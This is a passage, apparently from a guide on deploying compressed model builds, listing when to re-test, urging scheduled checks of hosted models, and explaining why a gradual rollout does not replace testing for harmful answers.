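- Prices change enough to alter which build is cheapest.
- Users report a harm that the original tests didn't cover.

Hosted models need a scheduled check as well, because a host can change the build without telling its customers.

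A gradual rollout makes it easier to switch back but doesn't replace testing. If the 4.5-bit build first handled 5% of the traffic, it would answer only one or two more harmful requests in a month than the original, too few to notice. Garbled replies, crashes and slow responses would show up much sooner. The deployer should decide before the rollout which failures will trigger a return to the previous build, and try switching back once while nothing is wrong.
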